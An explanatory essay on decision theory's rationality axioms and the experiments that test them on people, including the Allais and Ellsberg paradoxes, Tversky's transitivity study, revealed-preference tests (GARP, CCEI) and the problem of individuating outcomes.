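# Testing whether people and AI agents obey rationality axioms: experiments and conceptual argument

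## What do the axioms say, and what is in dispute about them?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices fit with what it wants and believes. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a single person. The standard version of the theory took shape between the 1920s and the 1950s. Its core is a short list of conditions on preferences, called the rationality axioms, which a rational agent supposedly meets. For example, transitivity requires that an agent that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefer tea to water.

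Psychologists and economists have tested these axioms on people since the 1950s, and researchers now run similar tests on AI models. What these tests could show depends on what the axioms are claims about, and people who disagree over whether "transitivity holds" often mean different things by it.

### Preferences, lotteries and utility

Someone who prefers A to B finds A more desirable, or more worth choosing, than B, but may think poorly of both. The usual notation starts from weak preference, written A ≽ B, which means that the agent finds A at least as good as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B but not B ≽ A. The agent is indifferent, written A ∼ B, when both A ≽ B and B ≽ A.

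If an agent can rank its options from best to worst, a theorist can assign them numbers, called utilities, so that preferred options get higher numbers. These utilities represent only the order of the options, so 3, 2, 1 would work as well as 1000, 2, 1. To measure how much more the agent likes one option than another, the theorist needs lotteries, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability.

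*Decision Theory* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The method is to offer her either Bangkok for certain or a ticket that gives some chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, and to adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. Suppose that happens at 3/4, and that Amsterdam is assigned a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1. The ticket's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, which is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, so Bangkok's utility is also 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If Amsterdam is assigned 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok's utility is 4. For the same reason, these utilities can't be compared between people. Two travellers could give identical answers even if one would be thrilled to go to Cardiff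 and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

Utility in this sense is a number that theorists construct from preferences, not a measure of pleasure. Economists once took utility to be pleasure and used it to explain preferences, holding that people prefer whatever gives them more pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts this change.

### The four axioms and the theorem

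The holiday calculation assumed that the traveller values a ticket by its expected utility. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four conditions on preferences.

Completeness requires that, for any two options A and B, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them (A ≽ B or B ≽ A). An investor who can rank any two portfolios satisfies it for portfolios. It is much less obvious that anyone can, or should be able to, rank a world in which two more people learn to read against one in which two more people reach the age of sixty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern, who thought it "very dubious" whether this idealisation was appropriate. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness.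 They think rationality constrains the judgements a person has but does not oblige her to have one about everything. A common weaker requirement, due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, allows gaps in an agent's preferences as long as the agent could fill them without breaking the other axioms.

Weak transitivity is the condition that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. For example, if Cardiff is at least as good as Bangkok for the traveller, and Bangkok is at least as good as Amsterdam, then Cardiff is at least as good as Amsterdam.

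Continuity is about trading off how good an outcome is against how likely it is. If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise: pA + (1−p)C ∼ B. The traveller's indifference at 3/4 is an example. Some people object to this axiom when A is a gain of ten dollars and C is death, because they would not accept any risk of death for ten dollars. But the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note, even though crossing carries a tiny risk of death.

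Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which the agent prefers. In symbols, for any C and any p above zero, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. If the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she also prefers "Cardiff on heads, Amsterdam on tails" to "Bangkok on heads, Amsterdam on tails". Many people break this axiom, without seeming irrational, in a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s, even though the axiom looks hard to deny in the abstract.

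Von Neumann and Morgenstern then proved a representation theorem about an agent with preferences over every lottery on a finite set of outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are tickets in further lotteries. The agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery L is EU(L) = Σ pₖ·u(Oₖ), where pₖ is the probability of outcome Oₖ. The function u is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

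Arithmetic shows that anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. Any two numbers can be compared, and their order is transitive, so the preferences are complete and transitive. If A is preferred to B and B to C, then as p rises from 0 to 1, the expected utility of pA + (1−p)C rises continuously from that of C to that of A and equals that of B at some point in between, which gives continuity. Mixing two lotteries with C multiplies both their expected utilities by p and adds the same amount to each, so their order cannot reverse, which gives independence.

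Deriving utility from the axioms takes more work, but it uses the same idea as the traveller example. By continuity, every other outcome is as good to the agent as some ticket that gives the best outcome with a certain chance and the worst outcome otherwise. That chance is the outcome's utility. By independence, the agent does not mind having each prize in a lottery replaced by its matching ticket. If the agent also treats a lottery over lotteries as the simple lottery it amounts to, only the best and worst outcomes are then left, and the overall chance of the best one equals the original lottery's expected utility. An agent that satisfies independence prefers a larger chance of the best outcome.

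Any subject who maximizes expected utility satisfies all four axioms, so a single real violation of any axiom rules out every utility function. An experimenter can therefore look for violations without knowing what the subject likes. Finding none proves less, because the theorem covers all lotteries and an experiment tests only a few.

The theorem lets us describe an agent that satisfies the four axioms *as if* it maximised expected utility. It doesn't imply that the agent calculates anything, or that anyone *should* satisfy the axioms. Similarly, a triangle is right-angled exactly when the squares on two of its sides add up to the square on the third, but that gives no one a reason to draw right-angled triangles. LessWrong's *VNM Theorem*, a page on a web forum popular with people who theorise about artificial agents, states the result correctly but then adds that "rational decision making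 is best-average-case decision making". That conclusion needs a further premise, that rational agents satisfy the four axioms, and the dispute is entirely about that premise.

### When the probabilities are the agent's own

Unlike lotteries, most decisions do not come with stated probabilities. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit may have weather statistics, but she still has to judge how far to trust them for this mountain on this day. The American statistician Leonard Savage dealt with such cases in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His framework consists of states of the world, which the agent cannot control, outcomes, which the agent cares about, and acts, which assign an outcome to every state. For instance, going for a stroll without an umbrella is the act that yields a miserable wet stroll if it rains and a very comfortable one if it does not.

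Savage derived both a utility function and a single probability function from preferences among acts alone. The probability function is usually taken to represent the agent's own degrees of confidence. For example, someone who would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than win the same prize if it lands tails evidently thinks heads is more likely.

Savage's counterpart of independence is the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, the choice between two acts should not depend on states in which both have the same result. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) illustrates it with four bets on a horse race.

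| Winner | Bet f | Bet g | Bet f′ | Bet g′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse A | $100 | nothing | $100 | nothing |
| Horse B | nothing | $100 | nothing | $100 |
| Horse C | nothing | nothing | $100 | $100 |

If horse C wins, f pays the same as g, and f′ pays the same as g′. When the two bets in a pair pay differently, f′ pays the same as f, and g′ pays the same as g. So by the principle, anyone who prefers f to g must also prefer f′ to g′.

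Savage illustrated the sure-thing principle with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the next election, would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, and therefore buys it. Pawitan and Lee object that the businessman compares only two acts, while the principle concerns four, and that the story instead illustrates dominance, the rule that an act with a better result in every state is the better act. The distinction matters because dominance is far harder to reject. Allais accepted a version of dominance and still rejected independence.

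The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes some of Savage's axioms as structural conditions rather than rules of rationality. Savage's proof needs them, but an agent could maximise expected utility without satisfying them. One is that the agent is not indifferent between all acts, and another in effect guarantees events of arbitrarily small probability. Savage's framework also includes acts that nobody could perform, such as one that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Experimenters cannot offer such acts, so part of the preference ordering that Savage assumed cannot be tested.

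### Three claims about one axiom

"Preferences are transitive" can be a descriptive, normative or constitutive claim. The descriptive claim is that a particular agent, or people in general, satisfy the axiom. The normative claim is that a rational agent ought to satisfy it. The constitutive claim is that nothing counts as having preferences unless it largely satisfies the axiom.

The descriptive claim seems to call for observation. Suppose there are a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups is indifferent between each cup and the next, but clearly prefers the first to the last. We could test whether people respond this way by serving them the coffee. If they do, they violate weak transitivity.

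This does not settle whether the drinker has done anything wrong, since one can attribute the violation to a coarse palate and still accept the norm. The normative claim seems to need an argument, and the philosophers Larry Temkin and John Broome disagree about it. Suppose a buyer compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by beauty, because a different feature stands out in each pair. Temkin sees no reason why these preferences should be transitive. Broome replies that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better", and that the desirability of a fully described car cannot depend on which car it is compared with. He adds that if the comparison does change something for the buyer, the description should include that change. A survey of car buyers would not settle this disagreement. Other defenders of the axiom argue from money pumps, which are series of trades that leave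 an agent with circular preferences worse off than when it began.

Savage distinguished the empirical use of the axioms from the normative use. He compared the normative use to logic, in which anyone who accepts certain propositions should accept what follows from them, even if many people fail to. Allais thought that the choices of people known to be sensible in other respects are evidence about what is rational. So it is also disputed whether observing people's choices can help settle what is rational, or whether that is a matter for argument alone.

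The constitutive claim comes chiefly from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who asked what it would mean to measure length with numbers if "longer than" were not transitive, and held that the same problem arises for "preferred to". Lee (2010), in *Reclaiming Davidson’s Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*, quotes a 1974 passage in which Davidson doubts that anyone can clearly say what should convince us that a man, at one time and without changing his mind, preferred a to b, b to c, and c to a. Davidson thought we can attribute a preference to someone only against a background of coherent attitudes. If that is right, a creature whose choices were circular everywhere would have no preferences, and so would not be irrational. The evidence for or against this claim seems to lie in how we ascribe preferences to anyone.

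Davidson had not always held this view. In the 1950s, when he ran experiments with the philosopher Patrick Suppes, he treated the axioms as hypotheses about a subject, "testable by observing his decisions". He then ran a study with Merrill Carlsmith in which people chose repeatedly between pairs of options, with no reward or feedback. Circular choices gradually disappeared, and after six sessions all the subjects were close to perfectly consistent. When the experimenters pooled each person's choices over all the trials and counted the option picked most often from each pair as the real preference, almost no inconsistency remained. Davidson later took this to show how easily an observer can find a rational pattern in choices. The results also support the descriptive claim that people break transitivity at first and stop with practice.

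Suppes (1985) objected in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* that it was hard to think of anything more thoroughly investigated than the transitivity of preference, and asked how Davidson proposed to evaluate the results. The objection has force against the view that violations of transitivity are inconceivable, but less against the weaker view that they make sense only as exceptions. If the weaker view is right, we would expect an experiment to find a few violations among many consistent choices.

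### Choices, or what lies behind them

The dispute is partly about what "preference" means. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without any reference to the mind. On this view, saying that someone prefers A to B describes a pattern in her choices. On the other view, a preference is a state of mind, usually a judgement that A is better than B, and it explains why she chooses A. Most philosophers take the second view. It is less clear which view most economists take. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have largely not followed Samuelson, but Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find the choice-only view still influential and, in some subfields, dominant.

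Dietrich and List reject that view. They argue mainly that the evidence for a theory is different from what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, choices could be the best or even the only evidence of a preference without being the preference itself. Dietrich and List add that no principle limits economists to evidence from choices, and that what people say or how their bodies respond may also be evidence of what they prefer.

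Whether someone satisfies the axioms can depend on which of the two readings is used. If preferences are choices, completeness can't be tested, because anyone who has to pick satisfies it automatically. If preferences are judgements, a person forced to choose between the destruction of the pyramids and the extinction of the giant panda will name one, but her answer may not reflect any judgement about how the two compare. Circular choices are circular preferences on the first reading, but on the second they may come from a slip or a change of mind.

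An experimenter records what a participant picks. Concluding that the participant broke an axiom also requires a view about what preferences are, and concluding that the participant was irrational requires a normative claim as well. Can an experiment decide only what the participant picked, or also whether they broke an axiom and whether they were irrational?

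## How are the axioms tested on people, and what do the tests find?

An experimenter can look for violations of the axioms in a person's answers to a few carefully chosen questions or in a long record of their choices. In 1952, Maurice Allais put two questions to an audience of economists in Paris that are still the best-known test of independence.

### Allais's two choices

In the first choice, option 1A is $1 million for certain, and option 1B is an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second choice, 2A is an 11% chance of $1 million and 2B is a 10% chance of $5 million. People typically choose 1A and 2B.

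To see what is odd about these answers, picture every option as a draw from the same 100 tickets.

| Option | 89 tickets | 10 tickets | 1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| 2A | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2B | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

On the 89 tickets, 1A pays the same as 1B, and 2A pays the same as 2B. On the other 11 tickets, 1A pays the same as 2A, and 1B pays the same as 2B. Someone who satisfies independence therefore chooses A both times or B both times.

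Utilities lead to the same conclusion. If a person who maximises expected utility prefers 1A to 1B, then u($1m) > 0.89·u($1m) + 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0). Subtracting 0.89·u($1m) from both sides leaves

0.11·u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0).

If she also prefers 2B to 2A, then 0.10·u($5m) + 0.90·u($0) > 0.11·u($1m) + 0.89·u($0). Subtracting 0.89·u($0) from both sides leaves

0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0) > 0.11·u($1m).

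This inequality reverses the previous one, so no utility function satisfies both unless winning nothing after turning down a sure million counts as a different outcome from winning nothing in the second choice.

Caution about risk does not explain the pattern. If the utility of $0 is set at 0, a person should choose A twice when $5 million has less than 1.1 times the utility of $1 million, and B twice when it has more. Savage himself made choices that violated the axioms when Allais questioned him, though he later took them back.

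The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tried a version with smaller, hypothetical prizes on 72 people in *Prospect Theory* (1979). Given a choice between a certain 2,400 Israeli pounds and a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, 82% preferred the certain 2,400. Kahneman and Tversky then removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, which left a 34% chance of 2,400 or a 33% chance of 2,500. Only 17% chose the 2,400 this time, and 61% made the majority choice in both questions. Careless answers alone would not produce this result, because if everyone maximised expected utility and slipped equally often on both questions, about the same share would choose the 2,400 each time.

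Other versions of the test give weaker results. Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko (2022) gathered 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is "a fragile empirical finding". It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, and when some of the probabilities are very small. It is also more likely when participants see a plain list of prizes and probabilities than when they see a lottery whose prize is a ticket in another lottery. In some designs the pattern reverses, and more people choose 1B and 2A than 1A and 2B. John List and Michael Haigh (2005) found the usual pattern less often among professional traders than among students, which may be an effect of experience.

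Economists have usually attributed the typical answers to the special appeal of certainty. But 1A is also the only one of the four options that always pays something. To separate the two explanations, Elif Incekara-Hafalir, Eungsik Kim and Jack Stecher (2021) added a third choice, in which the 89 shared tickets pay $8 million. Neither option then has a certain payoff, but only B can pay nothing. They found significant evidence that people avoid the chance of getting nothing, and no significant evidence that certainty itself attracts them.

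Experimenters can also ask people for amounts instead of choices. They replace the $5 million in the table with an unknown prize X and ask how large X must be to make 1B exactly as good as 1A, and how large to make 2B exactly as good as 2A. Anyone who maximises expected utility will give the same answer both times, the amount with 1.1 times the utility of $1 million. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) compares this kind of test with the usual one. Asking for amounts is attractive because the two answers show how much a person's attitudes to the two pairs differ, whereas two choices show only that they differ.

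### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) posed a similar problem for Savage's theory, in which the probabilities are the agent's own. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People choose between $100 if the ball is red and $100 if it is black, and then between $100 if it is red or yellow and $100 if it is black or yellow. These bets match the four on the horse race, with yellow in place of horse C, so choosing red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second violates the sure-thing principle. Ellsberg reported that people very often make these two choices. The first would mean that P(red) > P(black). The second would mean that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and therefore that P(black) > P(red), so no probabilities fit both. People who choose this way seem to prefer bets whose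 chances they know, here 30 in 90 and 60 in 90, a preference that economists call ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg questioned people only informally, but many later experiments have found the same behaviour.

### Transitivity when choices waver

Transitivity is harder to test because people often answer the same question differently when asked again. Circular choices can come from a slip or a change of mind. *Testing Transitivity* adds that they can come from differences between people when the experimenter combines their answers.

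Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) is the classic experiment. He used five gambles, each with one prize.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Tversky drew the chances as slices of a circle, which made neighbouring gambles look almost equally likely to win. He expected people to choose the neighbour with the larger prize, and so to prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. As with the thousand cups of coffee, the small differences in chances add up to an obvious one between A and E, so he expected people to choose E over A. From 18 students, he selected eight who seemed prone to the pattern and showed them each pair 20 times over several sessions. Several of the eight behaved roughly as he had predicted.

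Since nobody was perfectly consistent, Tversky tested weak stochastic transitivity, a version of transitivity that allows a person's choices to vary. Let P(A,B) be the probability that a person picks A when offered A and B. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P(A,B) ≥ ½ and P(B,C) ≥ ½, then P(A,C) ≥ ½. In effect, this treats the option that a person picks more often from a pair as the one she really prefers.

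Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that a person can break this condition without having intransitive preferences. Suppose her tastes shift, and she ranks three options ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each.

| Her order at the moment | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | A | B | A |
| BCA | B | B | C |
| CAB | A | C | C |
| Most frequent pick | A | B | C |

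She picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two times in three. Her most frequent choices form a circle, although she never holds a circular preference. The same thing can happen when a committee of three people votes on three options. Counting only the most frequent picks removed inconsistency in Davidson and Carlsmith's study, but here it creates an inconsistency that her preferences never had.

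To test whether someone always has some transitive order, even if the order changes, an experimenter can use the triangle inequality:

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1, for every choice of A, B and C.

Whenever the person's order puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C, so the three terms contribute 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. At any other moment, at least one of the first two terms contributes 0, so the total is again at most 1. The average over all moments therefore can't exceed 1 either. With up to five options, any set of choice probabilities that satisfies all these inequalities could have come from a mixture of transitive orders.

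The person with three shifting orders barely passes, because ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1. Someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A nine times in ten each fails clearly, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) note in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* that satisfying the triangle inequality does not guarantee satisfying Tversky's condition, weak stochastic transitivity, or vice versa. For example, a person who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 60% of the time satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but fails the triangle inequality. She must rank A above B and B above C together at least 80% of the time, so if all her orders were transitive, she would pick A over C at least that often.

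Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed experiments designed to produce intransitive choices and found that the data from many of them were consistent with transitive preferences. An earlier analysis had found the same for Tversky's own data. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* later applied the method to patients with damage to a region at the front of the brain, who chose up to 15 times between the same two items. Their choices varied but were still consistent with transitive preferences.

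Choices can be consistent with transitive preferences even when the person doesn't have them. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A half the time, and has the reverse preferences the other half. Her preferences are never transitive, but she picks each option half the time from every pair, so she passes both Tversky's test and the triangle inequality. The overall proportions don't show this because they don't record which answers she gave together.

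In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) criticises the approach of Regenwetter and colleagues on related grounds. Their analysis assumes that a person draws a new preference order at random for each choice. Birnbaum favours a model in which people's preferences stay fixed for at least a session, but people sometimes make errors in reporting them. An experimenter can estimate the error rate by asking the same question twice in one session. A participant whose preferences really are circular will usually answer the three questions in the same circle both times, while one who did so by mistake seldom will.

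The evidence that people's preferences are circular is therefore weaker than Tversky's experiment suggested. Some people may still have such preferences, but to show that someone does, an experimenter needs repeated answers from that one person and a defensible theory of her errors.

### Shopping as a test of rationality

A purchase reveals more than a choice between two gambles, because the buyer passes over everything else she could have afforded, not just one alternative.

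Suppose two goods cost 2 and 1 per unit, and a shopper with 10 to spend buys four units of the first and two of the second, written (4, 2). Later the prices are 1 and 2, and she buys (2, 4), again spending 10. Each time, the other bundle would have cost 8 (2×2 + 1×4 at the earlier prices, 1×4 + 2×2 at the later ones), leaving her 2 to spend on more of both goods. If she always wants more, her first purchase implies that she prefers (4, 2) to (2, 4), and her second implies the opposite.

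The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, extends this idea to any number of purchases. If a person bought bundle x when bundle y would have cost no more, then x is "directly revealed preferred" to y, and strictly so if y would have cost less. A person violates GARP if these relations form a cycle with at least one strict relation, as the shopper's two purchases do.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous and increasing utility function explains it. A function explains the list if each purchase gave the buyer at least as much utility as anything else she could afford. The function must be increasing, meaning that more is better, because a function that gives every bundle the same utility would explain any list of purchases.

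A utility maximiser must satisfy GARP. If she bought x when y cost less, she could have bought y and a little more of everything, so x must have higher utility than y. A forbidden circle would then give x a higher utility than itself.

The converse is harder. Afriat showed that when purchases satisfy GARP, one can give each purchase i a utility level uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ, the value of an extra unit of money at the time, such that for every pair of purchases

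uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of bundle j at the prices of purchase i − amount spent on purchase i).

If we replace bundle j with any other bundle, each right-hand side becomes an upper limit on that bundle's utility. Taking the lowest limit for each bundle gives a utility function that explains all the purchases. Afriat's theorem, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's, applies directly to the short list of choices that an experimenter has.

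Almost anyone who makes fifty purchases breaks GARP somewhere, so experimenters usually measure how badly. To compute Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), they multiply every budget by the same factor e when counting what the buyer could have afforded. The CCEI is the largest e at which the violations disappear. In the shopper's case, a factor of 0.9 leaves a budget of 9, and the bundle she passed over costs 8, so the violation remains. At 0.8, that bundle costs as much as the reduced budget, so neither relation is strict and she could be indifferent between the two bundles. Her CCEI is therefore 0.8, which economists usually take to mean that her inconsistency wasted up to 20% of her money.

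The economist Federico Echenique has criticised that interpretation, arguing that the index need not measure waste and that someone with less stable preferences can get a better score. Suppose the shopper is at first happiest spending 80% of her money on the first good, and her tastes then change so that she is happiest spending 80% on the second. She would buy exactly (4, 2) and then (2, 4). Each purchase would be the best one for her at the time, so she would waste nothing.

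Suppose another shopper's tastes change more and in the opposite direction, from spending 10% of his budget on the first good to spending 90%. He buys (0.5, 9) and then (9, 0.5). Each time, the other bundle would have cost 18.5, which he couldn't afford, so his CCEI is a perfect 1. The index therefore depends on whether the budgets expose a change of taste, as well as on how large the change is.

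A high score is also unimpressive if random choices would have earned one. A test's power is the chance that someone choosing at random will fail it. If one budget contains everything in the other, no pair of purchases on them can break GARP, so the test has no power. The shopper's two budgets cross, but they are still a weak test. Her purchases break GARP only if each lies on the third of its budget line that is inside the other budget. If she picks a point on each line at random, the chance of this is ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9, so she passes eight times out of nine. With fifty budgets, there are 1,225 pairs and a lucky pass is much less likely. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed comparing participants with simulated ones who choose at random from the same budgets, which is now a common check.

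### How much of the failure is due to expected utility?

Allais's questions test independence on the assumption that people obey the other axioms. A person who breaks transitivity, or who often chooses an obviously worse lottery, could pass or fail the test for reasons that have little to do with independence. *Ever since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests all the axioms together, using budgets.

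The participants were 168 undergraduates at two Californian universities. In each of 50 rounds, a participant divided a budget among three accounts, at prices a computer drew at random. The participant would receive only the tokens in one account, chosen at random with equal chances. Participants knew the probabilities, so they were choosing between lotteries. At the end, the computer picked one round for real payment.

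Dembo and colleagues scored each person on three increasingly strict versions of the CCEI. The basic score is the ordinary CCEI, which allows any increasing utility function. The middle score also requires choices to respect stochastic dominance, the rule that a lottery is better if it improves the chances of getting more. Because the three accounts are equally likely to pay, holding 10, 20 and 30 tokens gives the same lottery whichever account holds which amount. Someone who puts fewer tokens in a cheaper account than in a more expensive one could therefore swap the two amounts, keep the same lottery and save money. The strictest score requires expected utility, with U = ⅓u(x₁) + ⅓u(x₂) + ⅓u(x₃) for some increasing function u.

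| What must explain the choices | Median score | Participants above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing utility function | 0.968 | 63.1% |
| One that respects stochastic dominance | 0.898 | 28.0% |
| Expected utility | 0.874 | 16.1% |

Only 27 of the 168 participants satisfied GARP perfectly, and nobody was perfectly consistent with stochastic dominance or expected utility. But most of the inconsistency appeared even without requiring expected utility. On average, participants fell 0.125 short of a perfect score when the utility function had to respect dominance, and only another 0.023 short when expected utility was also required. For 143 participants, or 85%, the shortfall on dominance was larger than the extra shortfall on expected utility. The difference was statistically significant for nearly all of them when the economists repeated the analysis on random halves of each person's choices.

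Dembo and colleagues conclude that people depart much further from "ordering and/or monotonicity" than from independence, but ordering and monotonicity are rather different requirements. The median participant's score for utility maximisation was within 0.032 of perfect, so most people came fairly close to maximising some utility function. The score fell further, to 0.898, when the test also required choices to respect stochastic dominance. Some of this drop may come from carelessness about prices, and some from treating equally likely accounts differently, as a person with a favourite account would.

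These results are a problem for the theories that economists developed in response to Allais. Most of them, such as rank-dependent utility, which lets people give extra weight to the worst or best outcomes, drop independence but keep stochastic dominance, so they can explain only the small final part of the failure. Dropping transitivity doesn't help either, because every participant who broke GARP did so at least once with a direct conflict between two bundles, like the shopper's. A person with complete but circular preferences who always chose her best available bundle would never do that. Dembo and colleagues attribute these conflicts to incomplete preferences, but a misplaced click or a change of taste would produce the same choices.

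The third account makes this a demanding test of expected utility. Under the sure-thing principle, the way a person trades off tokens between two accounts should not depend on how many she has in the third, and her choices can break this rule. With only two accounts, the principle adds nothing to dominance, because two portfolios that match in one account differ only in the other, and everyone who likes money prefers the one with more there.

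To check the difference, the economists simulated people who chose at random but never violated stochastic dominance. More than 80% of these simulated people scored above 0.9 for expected utility with two accounts, but only a little over 20% did with three. High expected-utility scores in the many earlier experiments with two accounts are therefore weak evidence for the theory. Experimenters can also use three accounts to distinguish a direct conflict between two bundles from a longer circle, because with only two accounts every violation of GARP includes a direct conflict.

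These results don't show that the people who answered Allais's questions were just careless. In the budget experiment, every account had a probability of one third, so nobody faced the 1% chance of nothing that seems to matter so much in Allais's first choice. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko found the paradox mainly in cases with small probabilities, and the two results are compatible if people violate independence mostly in those cases. The scores also measure the size of violations in money, so a person could violate independence often with little effect on their score.

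### The same test with unknown probabilities

The results are different for Ellsberg's problem. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to an experiment that David Ahn and others published in 2014. The 154 participants in that experiment also each divided 50 budgets between three accounts. They knew that one account would pay with probability one third, but not how the remaining two thirds was split between the other two.

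People were no less consistent overall when they didn't know the probabilities. Twenty participants (13%) satisfied GARP perfectly, and the distributions of scores for both GARP and expected utility were statistically indistinguishable from those in the experiment with known probabilities. This is consistent with Ellsberg's findings, because someone who makes the choices he found to be typical can still be maximising a utility function, even though she can't be using a single set of probabilities.

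One participant scored 0.943 for utility maximisation but only 0.660 for expected utility. In almost every round she put nearly equal amounts in the two accounts with unknown probabilities, so it hardly mattered which was more likely. When Dembo and colleagues allowed utility functions that respect dominance but need not fit any single set of probabilities, her score rose to 0.928.

This change also improved the fit for many of the others. While 28.6% of participants scored above 0.9 for expected utility, 68.2% did under the wider class of theories. A more permissive theory always fits at least as well, so Dembo and colleagues compared the participants with simulated people whose choices departed at random from a single set of probabilities. The wider class improved the fit more for the real participants, which suggests that many were avoiding unknown probabilities and not simply making errors.

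For 80 of the 154, these theories could explain more of the failure than they left unexplained. When the probabilities were known, replacing expected utility with any theory that respects dominance had explained only about a fifth as much as it left unexplained. No single theory was best for everyone. A simple model of ambiguity aversion described 43% of participants better than any theory with one set of equal probabilities, while such a theory did better for 45%.

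## Can a choice ever prove that an axiom was broken?

The proof that people's typical answers to Allais's two choices conflict with expected utility depends on treating "nothing" as the same outcome in both. But someone who turns down a sure million and wins nothing may regret it bitterly, while someone who chose a 10% chance of a larger prize over an 11% chance of a million probably expected to win nothing anyway. If "nothing, when a sure million was on offer" is a separate outcome with its own utility, the conflict can disappear.

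Suppose that $1 million has a utility of 1, $5 million has 1.2, and winning nothing without regret has 0. In the second choice, 2B has an expected utility of 0.12 and 2A has 0.11. In the first choice, 1A has an expected utility of 1 and 1B has 0.89 + 0.12 + 0.01r, where r is the utility of winning nothing with regret. Option 1A is better if r is below −1, so regret has to lower utility by more than the difference between winning $1 million and winning nothing without regret. If $5 million has a utility of only 1.11, a tenth as much regret is enough.

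Philosophers use the term "individuation of outcomes" for deciding which outcomes count as the same. Drawing finer distinctions between outcomes can make a choice that seems to violate an axiom consistent with it. Without some limit on those distinctions, this is possible for every apparent violation.

### How redescription can excuse any choice

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines an investor named Herb who only wants a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative but likes it when Renault is. His preferences look like a plain case of circularity. But suppose he counts "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different outcomes. His order becomes

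Fiat (against Renault) ≻ Renault ≻ Volkswagen ≻ Fiat (against Volkswagen),

and the circle is gone. The same device straightens out any circle.

Relabelling the prizes can also make any choices fit independence. Suppose we label every prize in an experiment with the lottery it came from and the options on offer, then give a utility of 1 to each prize in a lottery the participant chose and 0 to each prize in a lottery she rejected. Each lottery's expected utility is then also 1 if she chose it and 0 if she rejected it. She therefore maximised expected utility whatever she chose, so her choices fit all four axioms. If she answers the same question differently the next day, we can add the date to the label.

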